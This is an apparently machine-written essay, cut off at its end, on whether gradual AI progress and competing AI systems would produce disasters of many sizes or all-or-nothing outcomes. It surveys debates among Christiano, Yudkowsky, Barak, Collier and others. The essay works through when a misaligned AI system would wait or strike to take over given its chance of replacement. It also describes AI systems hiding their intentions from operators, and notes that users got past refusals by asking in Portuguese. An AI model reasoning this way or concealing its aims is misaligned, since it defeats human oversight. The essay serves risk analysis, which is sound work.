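# Would gradual progress and many competing AI systems spread AI disasters across a range of sizes?

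## The claim and the terms it depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems could cause harms ranging from a crashed payment network to human extinction. Researchers who study the most severe harms disagree about how likely intermediate ones are. On the continuum view, AI disasters would occur at many sizes, with small ones common, large ones rare and no gap between moderate harm and extinction. On the all-or-nothing view, outcomes cluster at two extremes. Either people keep control of AI and the damage stays modest, or they lose control and the result is extinction or close to it.

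The answer affects what people should prepare for. If disasters come in many sizes, some early ones will probably serve as warning shots, meaning limited disasters that alert people to a larger danger of the same kind. If there are no mid-sized disasters, society gets little practice before the event that matters most. *How binary is longterm value*, an essay on how good or bad the far future might be, argues that work on existential risk looks especially useful if the future's value is roughly binary, because that value then rises in direct proportion as the worst outcomes become less likely. If value is spread evenly over the whole range, other ways of changing humanity's course deserve more of the effort.

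### The argument

The case for the continuum view runs as follows.

1. AI capability grows gradually, so each new system is only slightly more capable than the ones before it.
2. At any given time several AI systems, or the actors who run them, have comparable power.
3. A system that fails or turns on its users can therefore do only limited harm, because people have already dealt with something nearly as capable and because rivals can resist it.
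4. So AI disasters come in many sizes, and extinction is the far end of a range.

The first two premises are independent. A single company could improve its systems in small steps while staying far ahead of everyone else, and a sudden breakthrough could reach ten companies in the same month. The second premise depends on power relative to others, as the computer scientist Boaz Barak has emphasized.

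*Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* explains how the third step could work. If every AI system is only slightly better than earlier ones, including those that monitor it, then no new system is more powerful than all the earlier projects combined. Developers could notice a system working against them and shut it down. Readers who replied to the essay accepted that progress would come in small steps but doubted that this would make it safe. They argued that a misaligned system (one that pursues goals its developers or users did not intend) has no reason to rebel while it would lose. Until then it mostly follows instructions, so companies profit from deploying it and others like it. Each deployment adds a little risk. At some point that is hard to predict, the misaligned systems together have enough power to take control through a cascade of failures. The essay's author replied that at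 least one rebellion would fail before any succeeded, and that developers would learn from it.

That exchange exposes a gap in the argument. Small steps limit how much any one system adds, but not the combined effect of many systems. The third premise holds only if systems fail separately. If they share a model, a training method or an incentive, they may fail together (a correlated failure), and the rivals that should contain the damage would be contributing to it.

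The argument has a second gap, between steps 3 and 4. If the limits on harm always held, every disaster would be small, and there would be no continuum reaching up to extinction. The continuum view requires the limits to fail sometimes, and to different degrees, which the first two premises don't guarantee.

### Gradual does not mean long

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In a slow, or gradual, takeoff, slightly weaker systems change the world before the strongest ones arrive. In a fast, or abrupt, takeoff, capability jumps so quickly that the world has little experience with systems of intermediate ability.

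"Slow" is an unfortunate word for gradual AI progress. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom did classify takeoffs by duration, with slow ones lasting decades to centuries and fast ones minutes to days. Later writers mostly use "slow" to describe the shape of the progress curve. Raemon, in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, complains that readers keep taking the word to mean there will be extra time, and proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead. Raemon weakly expects smooth takeoffs to take less calendar time on average, because AI tools would speed up AI research throughout, whereas in a sharp takeoff they would contribute little until near the end.

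The shape is also hard to measure. The best-known test, from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, is whether the world economy doubles in size over some full four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, as AI Impacts records it. But *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could advance steadily and still have little visible effect on the economy until it was close to transforming it. Suppose, for example, that the part of the economy that AI drives starts at 1% of output and grows fivefold every year, while everything else stands still. Total output then rises by 4% in the first year, 19% in the second, 81% in the third and 223% in the fourth, even though the growth rate of the AI part never changes.

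Raemon credits Christiano with popularising the term "slow", but Christiano's views in late 2026 show that the term offers little reassurance. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports a Toronto lecture in which he described "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he put the chance of superintelligence within one year at about a third if developers do not slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, highlights his remark in that interview that there is very little chance of a transition "that looks smooth". Christiano was talking about how society would get through the change, which could be very rough even if AI capabilities grew without jumps.

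### Having power and losing it

A multipolar world is one in which several AI systems, or the actors who run them, have comparable power. The opposite is a unipolar world. *Paths to singleton* describes the extreme unipolar case, a "singleton", as a single superintelligent agent that controls everything and is overwhelmingly likely to stay in control. A multipolar world may or may not last, so the premise that many AI systems compete could be true at the start of a takeoff and false before the end.

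This competition would end if one actor gained a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to dominate all the others if it chooses. Even a weapon that nobody else has may not provide one. In *Superintelligence 7*, part of Katja Grace's 2014 reading group on Bostrom's book, participants discussed whether the atomic bomb had given the United States this advantage. One thought it might have in the first year or so after 1945, had the United States been willing to attack Soviet cities. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it.

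In the same discussion, Christiano calculated that an AI project with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries if its productivity rose a thousandfold, and would have only a modest share of world output if it rose ten-thousandfold. He saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional unless change was rapid. This is one way the first premise supports the second, since a lead that large is hard to build in small steps while others are also improving.

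An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*) divide it into extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment. Disempowerment means that humans lose influence over what happens to them. It is partial if they keep some resources and a say in decisions, and full if they keep neither. Under the Sienickis' definitions, even a deep loss of influence is existential only if it is permanent and there is no realistic way to reverse it.

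People can lose everything in this sense without dying. Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems are in control, and that neither an ordinary person nor a president could stop them, just as an ordinary person couldn't stop the US military. He thinks it's reasonably likely that many people would die, but he thinks even a takeover that killed nobody would be "sort of the end of human sovereignty".

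### Onset and outcome

How quickly a catastrophe arrives (its onset) is separate from how bad things are when it is over (its outcome). Writers on AI risk often conflate the two, perhaps because the most familiar story, in which one machine becomes superintelligent overnight and kills everyone, is extreme in both.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a published scenario called CyberChain Reaction, which is a good example of a disaster with a sudden onset and a limited outcome. The table includes it alongside an example of each of the other combinations.

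| | Terminal outcome | Intermediate outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Sudden onset** | One system leaps ahead of all others and kills everyone within days. | An AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure. Hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, people pull the systems offline, and recovery is slow (Stix and colleagues). |
| **Gradual onset** | Institutions hand decisions to AI year after year, until people have no realistic way to take them back (Sienicki and Sienicki). | AI-run firms slowly gain most economic influence, but people keep property, votes and a veto over major decisions. |

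The argument's first premise, that progress is gradual, concerns the table's rows, while its conclusion, that disasters would be spread across a range of sizes, concerns the columns. A gradual rise in capability makes the top-left cell less likely, but that doesn't by itself make the right-hand column more likely. The probability could shift to the bottom-left cell instead, which is where theorists of "accumulative" risk expect the danger.

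"Intermediate" disasters can vary widely in size. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios in which humans lose control of AI, and could estimate a dollar cost for 12. Eight of these were bounded, meaning people could eventually contain the damage, perhaps at great cost. The other four ended in extinction. The estimates ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion.

Those 12 scenarios are the ones that authors chose to describe in enough detail for a cost estimate, and the cost of extinction is unusually easy to estimate. The scenarios are therefore not a representative sample of possible futures. The researchers also left out human disempowerment because they considered it too uncertain, which removes most of the bottom row of the table. They used one cost estimate for both the severity and the persistence of each scenario, so their chart cannot show a disaster that is mild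 but permanent.

### Two curves

Let D be the death toll of the worst AI disaster in a fixed period, say the next hundred years, and let S(x) be the chance that D exceeds x. S falls or stays level as x rises. The drop in S between two values of x is the chance that D lies between them, so if S is flat over a range of sizes, the worst disaster has no chance of being in that range.

The numbers in the chart below are invented for illustration. C marks the continuum view, A the all-or-nothing view, and X a point where they coincide. Each step to the right multiplies the deaths by ten, except the last, which represents the death of all of humanity.

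```
Chance
  64% | C
  32% | A     C
  16% |       A     C
   8% |             A     X     A     A     A     A
   4% |                         C
   2% |                               C
   1% |                                     C
 0.5% |                                           C
      +---------------------------------------------
        1k    10k   100k  1M    10M   100M  1bn   all
                    Deaths exceed x
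```

The C curve is a power law, a distribution in which each tenfold rise in size cuts the frequency by the same factor. Here the factor is two, which gives S(x) = 0.64 × (x/1,000)^−0.3. The A curve falls at first, since people who hold the all-or-nothing view can expect accidents too. It is flat at 8% from 100,000 deaths onward because, on this view, any disaster larger than that kills everyone.

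With these numbers, the continuum view implies more disasters but a much smaller chance of extinction, 0.5% against 8%. It would be hard to tell which view is right by waiting to see what happens. The chance that the worst death toll falls between a million and a billion is 7% on the C curve and zero on the A curve. One such disaster would therefore refute the A curve, but a century without one would be only weak evidence against the C curve, which puts the chance of that outcome at 93%.

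Deaths are also an incomplete measure of severity. A takeover that killed nobody would appear at the far left of this chart, among the non-events, even though it might permanently end human control. Someone could therefore accept the C curve for deaths and still think disempowerment is all-or-nothing.

### The dispute in its shortest form

*Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction* starts from a deliberately simplified story that its author attributes to the rationalist community around LessWrong. In the story, someone builds an extremely powerful AI. The result is close to utopia if its makers have solved alignment, and otherwise everybody dies. The resulting probability distribution for the value of the future has two peaks, one near 0% of what is possible and the other near 100%.

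The author expects a future closer to the present, with a compromise among many parties, for four reasons. AI capability will increase gradually, so weaker systems will already have changed the world, probably making it more resilient, before any system could permanently disempower humanity. Abilities will be uneven, and a superhuman mathematician need not be superhuman at anything else. Alignment may turn out to be relatively easy. People will find it easier to trade with AI systems than many writers suppose. The author calls this a quick and dirty list, and states these expectations more than defends them.

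A different reader raised a similar objection with a researcher who had helped to classify seven stories of AI takeover. The reader thought that the borders between good and bad outcomes were soft. The researcher agreed that some takeovers might be only ambiguously bad, and that something like modern civilisation might survive one, but argued that outcomes still don't form a continuous spectrum, because humans either keep control of the future or go on losing more of it over time.

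The researcher is right that a few in-between cases prove little, because a distribution can have some probability everywhere and still have two tall peaks. But the claim that people would lose more and more influence assumes that partial disempowerment cannot last. Intermediate outcomes would be more common if people could keep a minority share of power through trade or law, or because rival AI systems need them. They would be rare if every loss of influence made the next one easier, even if the process began slowly.

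The two curves of death tolls count disasters, while the two peaks of future value describe the long-run outcome. A world could suffer dozens of AI accidents of every size and then permanently lose control of AI. Both the continuum view of disasters and the two-peaked view of the future would be correct in that world.

### Kinds of evidence

No one has observed a takeoff, so all the evidence is indirect, and each kind bears on a different part of the argument. Arguments and scenarios can show that a path from gradual growth to a terminal outcome is coherent, but not how likely it is. Formal models can identify the conditions under which a small lead compounds into dominance or a weaker party keeps its share. Records of past wars provide distributions of death tolls, but only for conflicts in which humans were on every side. Measurements of AI progress directly test the premise that progress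 is gradual, and the gaps between developers test the premise that many systems will compete. Experiments with groups of AI agents can show whether they check one another or fail together, though only at small scale and with present-day models. Incidents provide data on less severe harms and show whether governments and companies respond to warnings, but as Sienicki and Sienicki stress, evidence that AI can cause severe disruption falls short of evidence that it can cause extinction. Surveys and forecasts report how much probability informed people put on each outcome, but they are only as good as the other evidence those people have seen.

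## The argument from gradual growth to smaller disasters

Gradual growth in AI capability could keep disasters small through four steps.

1. Before anyone builds an AI system that could take over the world, someone builds a slightly worse one.
2. Companies deploy the slightly worse system as soon as it is profitable.
3. Some deployed systems fail. They cannot do very much, so their failures cannot do very much damage.
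4. People notice the damage and improve their defences before a stronger system arrives.

Suppose a hospital lets an AI system order its drugs, and a mistake leaves one ward without insulin for a day. A later version orders for the whole city, and another for the country. If each version takes on only slightly more work than the last, hospitals will see a ward run short before a whole city can, and by then they will probably have started keeping a reserve. Disasters would then come in many sizes, and the smaller ones would mostly come first.

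Few writers reject the first step outright. Most of the disagreement is about whether the rest follows from it.

### Why someone would build a slightly worse version first

The dispute goes back to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson debated it on a blog with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The blogger Scott Alexander recalls the debate in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Hanson expected AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution, which took decades and didn't happen at any single moment. Yudkowsky expected the whole process to take between a few hours and a few years. Hanson also thought the first human-like AIs would be uploaded human brains. Machine learning has since progressed much faster than brain uploading, and Christiano has become the best-known defender of the gradual view.

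Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that somebody will build a slightly worse version of a machine before the machine itself, because the worse version is easier to build. He also argued that a system slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent AI would already transform the world, bringing almost as much economic growth and military power. The second claim matters more here, because a weaker system that nobody uses can't cause a mid-sized disaster.

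Christiano's test for gradual growth is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. World output now doubles about every 25 years, which means growth of just under 3% a year. A four-year doubling requires about 19% a year. Christiano was therefore predicting four years of growth averaging six or seven times today's rate before output first doubled in a single year.

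Both sides argue from past technology. Christiano's examples include ships, computers and chess engines, all of which improved along fairly steady curves. Yudkowsky prefers the atomic bomb, the Wright brothers' aeroplane and Bitcoin. In his comments on Christiano's essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he points out that the Wright brothers built prototypes, but not ones that flew 80% slower. He also asks which earlier cryptocurrency had nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. A precursor can have almost all the parts of a later technology but almost none of its effect. Alexander complains that there are so many technologies to choose from that either side can find the pattern it wants.

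Christiano and Yudkowsky argued longest over the example of human evolution. Humans have brains much like those of chimpanzees, yet only humans build nuclear plants. Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a few simple changes could greatly improve abilities that had mattered little until then. AI companies, however, select for usefulness all the time. If a simple change would make a product ten times better, they will probably find it early, before many such changes can add up to a sudden leap. Yudkowsky replied that human evolution still proves that a small change in design can open up many fields at once.

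Alexander came to think that the chimpanzee comparison deserves little weight, which seems right for forecasting. The comparison shows that usefulness can jump suddenly when nothing is selecting for it, but a company with customers does select for usefulness.

### What would show up in the economy

Yudkowsky does not expect Christiano's years of rapid growth. Yudkowsky and Christiano record his main forecast as growth staying at 5% a year "and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He expects this partly because bureaucracy delays the use of AI. An AI system that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves almost no time, because most of the delay comes after the design. A system that can drive a car needs a government's permission to use the roads, but a system could kill people without permission. Useful AI could therefore still be awaiting approval in the last years before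 a catastrophe.

Christiano has answered objections of this kind by saying that he expects companies to develop AI products much faster than earlier technologies. They could then deploy each version, and speed up the economy, in the months or years before a much better version arrives. This answer works best for software, where a company can often release a new version without a regulator's approval, and less well for medicine and transport.

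The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who reported that answer and remained unconvinced, has a more general objection to watching economic output. He argues that the point of no return is what matters, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk. Some AI abilities make the economy grow after a delay, while others, such as persuasion, might let AI systems escape human control after a different delay. Growth is not guaranteed to come first, because an AI system seeking control needs only to neutralise its opponents, whereas faster growth requires new technology to spread through much of the world.

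Kokotajlo offers European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and others could do little to reverse this, but growth in world output did not accelerate much until around 1850. The precedent is a good reason not to rely on faster output growth as a warning. But it gives little reason to expect all-or-nothing outcomes, because the conquests took centuries and brought wars and epidemics of many sizes.

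Even steady AI progress with no early takeover might fail Christiano's test. A reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, evidently by Christiano, works through a simple case. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human work, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Human output stays constant at 1, and AI output, A, triples every year. Total output doubles over the coming year when

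3A + 1 = 2(A + 1), so A = 1.

The first one-year doubling therefore begins when AI produces as much as people do, and total output rises from 2 to 4 during that year. Four years before it begins, AI output was 1/81 and the total was 1.012. Over those four years the total grew by a factor of 2/1.012, or 1.98, slightly less than a doubling.

Human output would not stay constant, and growth of only about 0.4% a year would reverse the result. If human output grew by 3% a year, total output would grow by a factor of about 2.2 in the four years before the first one-year doubling.

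The case is close only because threefold growth is near the critical rate. If AI output grows by a factor of k each year and human output is constant, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI output is 1/(k − 2) times human output. Small changes in k therefore make a large difference to when that doubling begins.

| Yearly growth factor of AI output | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins (human output = 1) | Growth of total output in the four years before |
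|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.00 | 185% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 98% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.33 | 33% |

The reply's author thought that AI's economic output was already growing faster than threefold, but gave several reasons why the real economy would change less abruptly than the model. People and AI systems usually produce more together than they would separately. The supply of computers grows more slowly than the supply of AI labour, and investment cannot keep rising at its recent pace. Other factors would make takeoff faster. For example, AI companies might put most of their systems to work on AI research, speeding up progress while AI was still a small part of the economy.

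On balance, the author had become less confident in a slow takeoff, and had raised the estimated chance of a fast one, by the four-year test, from 30% in 2018 to between 40% and 50%. Most of that probability was on cases close to the boundary between slow and fast. The author gave less than 10% to a leap that skips the intermediate stages.

Cases near the test's boundary hardly matter to someone preparing for disasters, though they matter a great deal to someone betting on the test. Output growth of 98% over four years gives people about as much experience of intermediate AI as growth of 102%. The four-step argument depends on how much weaker systems have done in the world, and how visibly they have failed, before the strongest ones arrive, and output is only a rough measure of both.

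### How smooth growth can end abruptly

Someone could accept nearly all of Christiano's argument and still expect an abrupt end. Alexander imagines an AI system whose effective IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 leads only to a paper about a benchmark in a minor journal, but progress at the same rate from 66 to 200 changes society completely within a year.

Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, makes the same point with a military analogy. A ruler feels safe from a coup because the general gets only one new soldier a day, but eventually the general has enough soldiers to stage one. The general's earlier behavior may be a poor guide to what the general will do then.

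The threshold objection is that even if an AI system's ability grows without jumps, its chance of taking control if it tried could go from almost 0 to almost 1 over a narrow range of ability. Hardly any systems would then have an intermediate chance of success, and few takeover attempts would come close and fail.

Systems that plan ahead would make the change sharper. Yudkowsky considers an AI system that could hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators. It would do nothing suspicious because it would expect to get caught, but a slightly more capable system that could hide everything would act. The weaker system might exist only two hours before the stronger one.

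Clara Collier, who edits the magazine *Asterisk*, doubts that *p* is so steep. She argues that there is no IQ at which a system becomes capable of world domination, because success depends on how other people, perhaps with AI systems of their own, respond. Taking over may also require more than intelligence. Stories of AI takeover often involve engineered organisms, and the biologists she consulted were extremely sceptical that anyone could make them without long rounds of physical experiments. She expects a wide range of ability levels at which AI systems outperform human experts but still could not take over alone. Takeover attempts by systems in that range might fail and do serious damage.

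So the steepness of *p* is one crux of the debate. Nobody has measured it, and it would change as defenders improved. For example, a general who gains a soldier a day gets no closer to a successful coup if the palace guard grows just as fast.

However steep it is, the threshold matters only for systems that choose when to strike. It doesn't affect accidents, such as a drug-ordering system misreading a spreadsheet, or misuse, such as a criminal using AI to write malware. Accidents and misuse could therefore produce disasters of many sizes while deliberate takeovers stayed all-or-nothing. People would then get plenty of practice dealing with AI failures, but little of it would involve takeover attempts.

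### Acting now or waiting

A misaligned system that would lose a rebellion today has reason to wait only if waiting is safe. Its developer might replace it first.

Suppose the system has a 0.2 chance of taking control if it tries now, and a 0.9 chance if it waits until it is stronger. Let *r* be the chance that the developer replaces it before then. The system cares only about taking control, so it regards failure and replacement as equally bad. Waiting gives it a 0.9(1 − *r*) chance of success, so it does better to wait if

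0.9(1 − *r*) > 0.2, which means *r* < 0.78, approximately.

That is a high rate of replacement. If the wait lasts two years, the system does better to act at once only if its chance of being replaced is more than about 6% every month. The table below shows what would happen at different values of *r* if the system always makes the better choice.

| Chance of replacement, *r* | Better choice | Takeover | Failed attempt | Replacement with no incident |
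|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Wait | 81% | 9% | 10% |
| 0.50 | Wait | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| 0.75 | Wait | 22.5% | 2.5% | 75% |
| 0.85 | Act now | 20% | 80% | 0% |

While *r* is below 0.78, faster replacement makes both successful takeovers and failed attempts less likely. Above that level, the system acts immediately. It then has a 20% chance of success, however often the developer replaces its models, and in the other 80% of cases people see the attempt fail. Frequent replacement therefore makes early, mostly smaller disasters more likely, while systems that face little risk of replacement wait. A developer who rarely retired a model would see few attempts and might wrongly conclude that its models were safe.

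The numbers describe a single system, and each replacement faces the same choice, perhaps with a better chance of success. If a replacement's chance of immediate success is 0.6 instead of 0.2, it acts immediately whenever *r* exceeds one third. A developer who keeps replacing models with stronger but no better aligned ones would still see early attempts, but they would be much less likely to fail.

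A system might also care more about its goals than about being the one to achieve them. Let *s* be the chance that its replacement shares those goals and will have the same 0.9 chance later. Waiting is then better if *r*(1 − *s*) is below 0.78. If *s* is 0.25, waiting is better even when replacement is certain. Successive models from one company may well share goals because the company trains them in similar ways, which would make silence more common than in the simple calculation.

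Mistakes would have the opposite effect. A system that estimates its chance of taking over at 90% when it is really 5% will probably make the kind of failed takeover attempt that the continuum view predicts. The more varied the systems in use, the more likely one of them is to be overconfident.

### The dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

These arguments reached a much larger audience in September 2025, when Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, it will kill everyone. Reviewers who took the danger seriously disagreed about whether this conclusion requires an abrupt takeoff.

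Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity gets only one shot at the real test. Collier's *More Was Possible* replies that if progress is continuous, even if it is fast, people will get more than one shot, because they can learn from systems that resemble the dangerous ones. It argues that only a radical discontinuity would justify Yudkowsky and Soares's certainty that every attempt to prevent disaster must fail.

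Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, responded in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He pointed out that the AI in the book's fictional scenario cannot improve itself much, and becomes vastly superintelligent only after humans have lost control. He also argued that people can learn from earlier experience and still get only one attempt, as they would if they had to deflect an asteroid using what they knew about spacecraft. Similarly, a weaker AI that tries to take over and fails may teach people something, but it gives them no experience of a system strong enough to succeed. Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also denied that the book depends on an intelligence explosion or on there being only one powerful AI.

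Replying in the comments on Harms's essay, Collier withdrew some of her wording about an intelligence explosion as too extreme, but maintained that the book's story needs a large jump. In the story, engineers leave an AI system called Sable to think for sixteen hours, and it works out how to escape and eventually take over. Another commenter replied that Sable differs from earlier models only in degree, and that the technical advances behind it are no larger than those between real generations of models. The commenter added that any continuous story must have a first time that such a plan would work.

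Collier is right that something in the story has to be abrupt, but capability could grow gradually and still cross a steep threshold. Her disagreement with the book is also narrower than it first appears. She would accept that there is an unacceptably high chance of everyone dying, but she rejects certainty that everyone will. A steep threshold can't justify that certainty, because nobody knows where it is or how steep it is.

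Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found a different gap in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, he sympathises with the claim that superintelligence would be fatal if someone built it with today's methods in a world like today's. But he thinks the world may be very different by then. People may have lived with powerful AI for years, and researchers may be used to models whose unintended actions have noticeably bad consequences. Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion requires that none of this changes the outcome, and Shlegeris complains that they barely argue for that. He expects the intervening period to offer many opportunities to reduce the risk.

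Shlegeris also questions whether a stronger AI would cause a deadlier takeover. He expects a vastly superior system to kill fewer people on average, because it could take what it wanted without killing anyone, while a system barely able to take control might have to kill people to win. If he is right, gradual progress could make a takeover deadlier, because the first system capable of one would be only barely capable.

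The philosopher William MacAskill defended gradualism most directly. He imagines people first learning to control AI that is slightly below human level, then using its labour to control the next, slightly stronger system, and so on. He does not think this makes the danger small. He has put the risk from AI at between 1% and 10%, and his best guess is that fully automated AI research would fit three to five years of progress into one.

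In reply, Bensinger compared abrupt and gradual takeoffs to driving off cliffs of 2,000 and 200 feet. He doubts that the ladder would work, because AI systems clever enough to solve the alignment problem would probably also be clever enough to have dangerous aims of their own. Yet his account of the years before the catastrophe resembles the continuum view in many ways. In his account, companies run into each mishap that the technology allows, find a cheap repair, and continue until a larger one occurs. The first three steps of the argument therefore happen, but the fourth fails because people repair each fault without becoming much better prepared for the next.

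### How quickly people and organisations change

Slow adoption might keep failures small for longer. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of society's transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. For instance, AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025).

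If they are right, a more capable model does not immediately gain more power over the world. Hospitals adopt the drug-ordering system one at a time, so a fault harms the early adopters first. Gradual adoption strengthens the third step of the argument because it limits what a system can damage as well as what it can do.

The same slowness weakens the fourth step, because the hospitals, regulators and legislatures that would have to respond to a failure are also slow to change. Kapoor and colleagues recognise the problem, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, and want serious reform of existing institutions.

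Yudkowsky also relies on slow institutions, but he draws the opposite conclusion, that they hold back useful AI without restraining dangerous AI. Which argument the delays support depends on whether they would also slow an attacker. A misaligned system would not seek regulatory approval, so regulatory delay would not protect anyone from it, but the system would still have to wait for a cell culture to grow. Collier's point about biological experiments is therefore better evidence that harm would stay limited than the slow approval of self-driving cars is.

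### Whether small disasters teach people anything

Alexander explains the hopeful case for warning shots. In a gradual takeoff, it becomes obvious that something enormous is happening before the situation is desperate. People have time to test systems that are slightly below human level and to involve governments, so they don't have to get everything right in advance.

Yudkowsky thinks this assumes that other people will react as AI safety researchers would. In 2021 he pointed to Covid, which came in fairly predictable waves, yet rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of the doses they needed. He also doubts that the response to a disaster is proportional to its size. If somebody had killed 100 people by flying a small plane into a building before September 2001, he argues, the world's reaction would not have been a proportionally smaller version of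 its reaction to the 11 September attacks. Political reactions may have thresholds of their own, so a dozen small AI disasters could produce less change than one large one. Harms writes that developers already notice a steady trickle of warning signs, but that none is blatant enough to make most of them change course.

People can also learn the wrong lesson. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an early AI system avoids doing things its operators would detect as bad. The operators may take this as good news, when the system has begun to learn what they can see. A fix can be too narrow. Yudkowsky and Soares recount that AI companies trained chatbots in 2022 to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, but did the training in English. In 2024, users could still get around the refusals by asking in Portuguese.

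A larger disaster could leave people less able to deal with the next one. Kapoor and colleagues regard existing institutions as an important source of stability while AI spreads. An attack that closed hospitals and emptied a government's emergency budget would weaken some of those institutions when they were most needed. If the public blamed the regulator, people would take its next warning less seriously. A government that had just lost a payment network to a foreign AI system might also speed up its own AI programme instead of slowing it down. Mid-sized disasters could therefore make a terminal one more likely, even if each was survivable.

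The speed of the response also matters a lot. Alexander describes a hypothetical AI system whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months. It needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that would destroy humanity, so its best strategy is to lie low for a year. If an accident with some other system at the start of that year led to a law that took two years to pass, the law would come a year too late.

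## The argument from a balance of power among AI systems

Other AI systems might stop a dangerous AI system even when a law that takes two years to pass may come too late. This is the hope behind the second premise of the continuum view, that several systems have comparable power at any given time. Barak makes this case in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), where he argues that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence.

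Barak uses Kim Jong Un as an example. North Korea probably has more than 50 nuclear bombs at least as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and a country with its weapons might have ruled the world 200 years ago. Today it is poor and isolated, because other countries are much stronger. Barak concludes that the damage an unaligned agent can do depends on its power relative to others. He agrees that a lone superintelligence that wanted to destroy humanity would succeed.

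The engineer Eric Drexler drew a similar distinction in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute. He distinguished a "supercapability", an ability that is enormous by present standards, from a "superpower" in Bostrom's sense, an ability that substantially exceeds that of the rest of the world combined. At most one agent can have a particular superpower at a time. If many systems are superintelligent, perhaps none of them has a superpower.

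### Attackers, defenders and everyone else

Barak treats intelligence as roughly proportional to compute, meaning computing power. Attackers use some of the world's compute to cause harm, defenders use some to prevent it, and everyone else uses the rest for ordinary business. Let *D* be the defenders' compute and *A* the attackers'. Let *d* and *a* be amplification factors, which measure how much useful work each side gets from a unit of compute. The balance holds if

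*d* × *D* > *a* × *A*.

Suppose the world has 100 units of compute, of which defenders have 10, attackers have 1 and neutral users have 89. If AI gives both sides an amplification factor of 20, defence beats attack by 200 to 20. But if the factor for attack is 300, the attackers win by 300 to 200 with a tenth of the defenders' compute. The balance holds as long as the ratio of attack's amplification factor to defence's (*a*/*d*) is smaller than the ratio of defenders' compute to attackers' (*D*/*A*), which is 10 here.

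Barak accepts that the factors may be unequal but says the attackers' advantage is not infinite. That is true, but a finite advantage can still be larger than the defenders' lead.

A balance that looks comfortable may also depend on which side mobilises the neutral compute first. In the second case, a government that redirected 10 neutral units to defence would put defence back ahead, at 400 to 300. Attackers could also take neutral compute, and with equal factors they would draw level by stealing 9 of the 89 units.

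### How quickly damage rises with effort

Barak also expects very large attacks to be disproportionately difficult. He points out that killing a thousand people in one terrorist attack is much harder than killing the same number in many smaller ones. He expects damage to follow an S-shaped curve as the attacker's effort increases. Better defences would stretch the curve, so the same damage would take more effort, and killing everyone would remain extremely hard.

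A simple formula shows why the exact shape matters. Let *e* be the attacker's effort, divided by the effort needed to kill half of humanity. Suppose the share of humanity that dies is

*e*ⁿ / (1 + *e*ⁿ).

This gives an S-shaped curve when effort is plotted on a logarithmic scale, and *n* sets how steep the curve is. Killing 99% instead of 90% multiplies the required effort by 11 to the power 1/*n*.

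In the discussion after his essay, Barak suggested that killing 99% of people would take ten times as much effort as killing 90%, or maybe more. That corresponds to an *n* of about 1 or less. A reader thought it would take about twice as much effort, which corresponds to an *n* of about 3.5.

| Attacker's effort, *e* | Share killed if *n* = 1 | Share killed if *n* = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.00001% |
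| 0.1 | 9% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 91% | 99.97% |
| 100 | 99% | 99.99999% |

Whether the factor is two or ten largely determines whether the continuum view or the all-or-nothing view is right. With the steep curve, most attackers kill either a very small share of humanity or nearly all of it. With the shallow curve, attackers of different strengths cause disasters of very different sizes, and even the strongest attacker in the table leaves about 80 million people alive. But on this curve, an attacker with a tenth of the effort needed to kill half of humanity would still kill more than 700 million people.

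Nobody knows the value of *n*, and it probably differs between weapons. An AI system might also gain control without killing everyone. The same reader imagined a system that starts with 0.1% of the world's resources and destroys 99.95% of its adversaries. It would then have about twice the survivors' resources and could probably outgrow them. The flat top of Barak's curve would help prevent extinction but not a takeover.

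### Whether defenders can keep up

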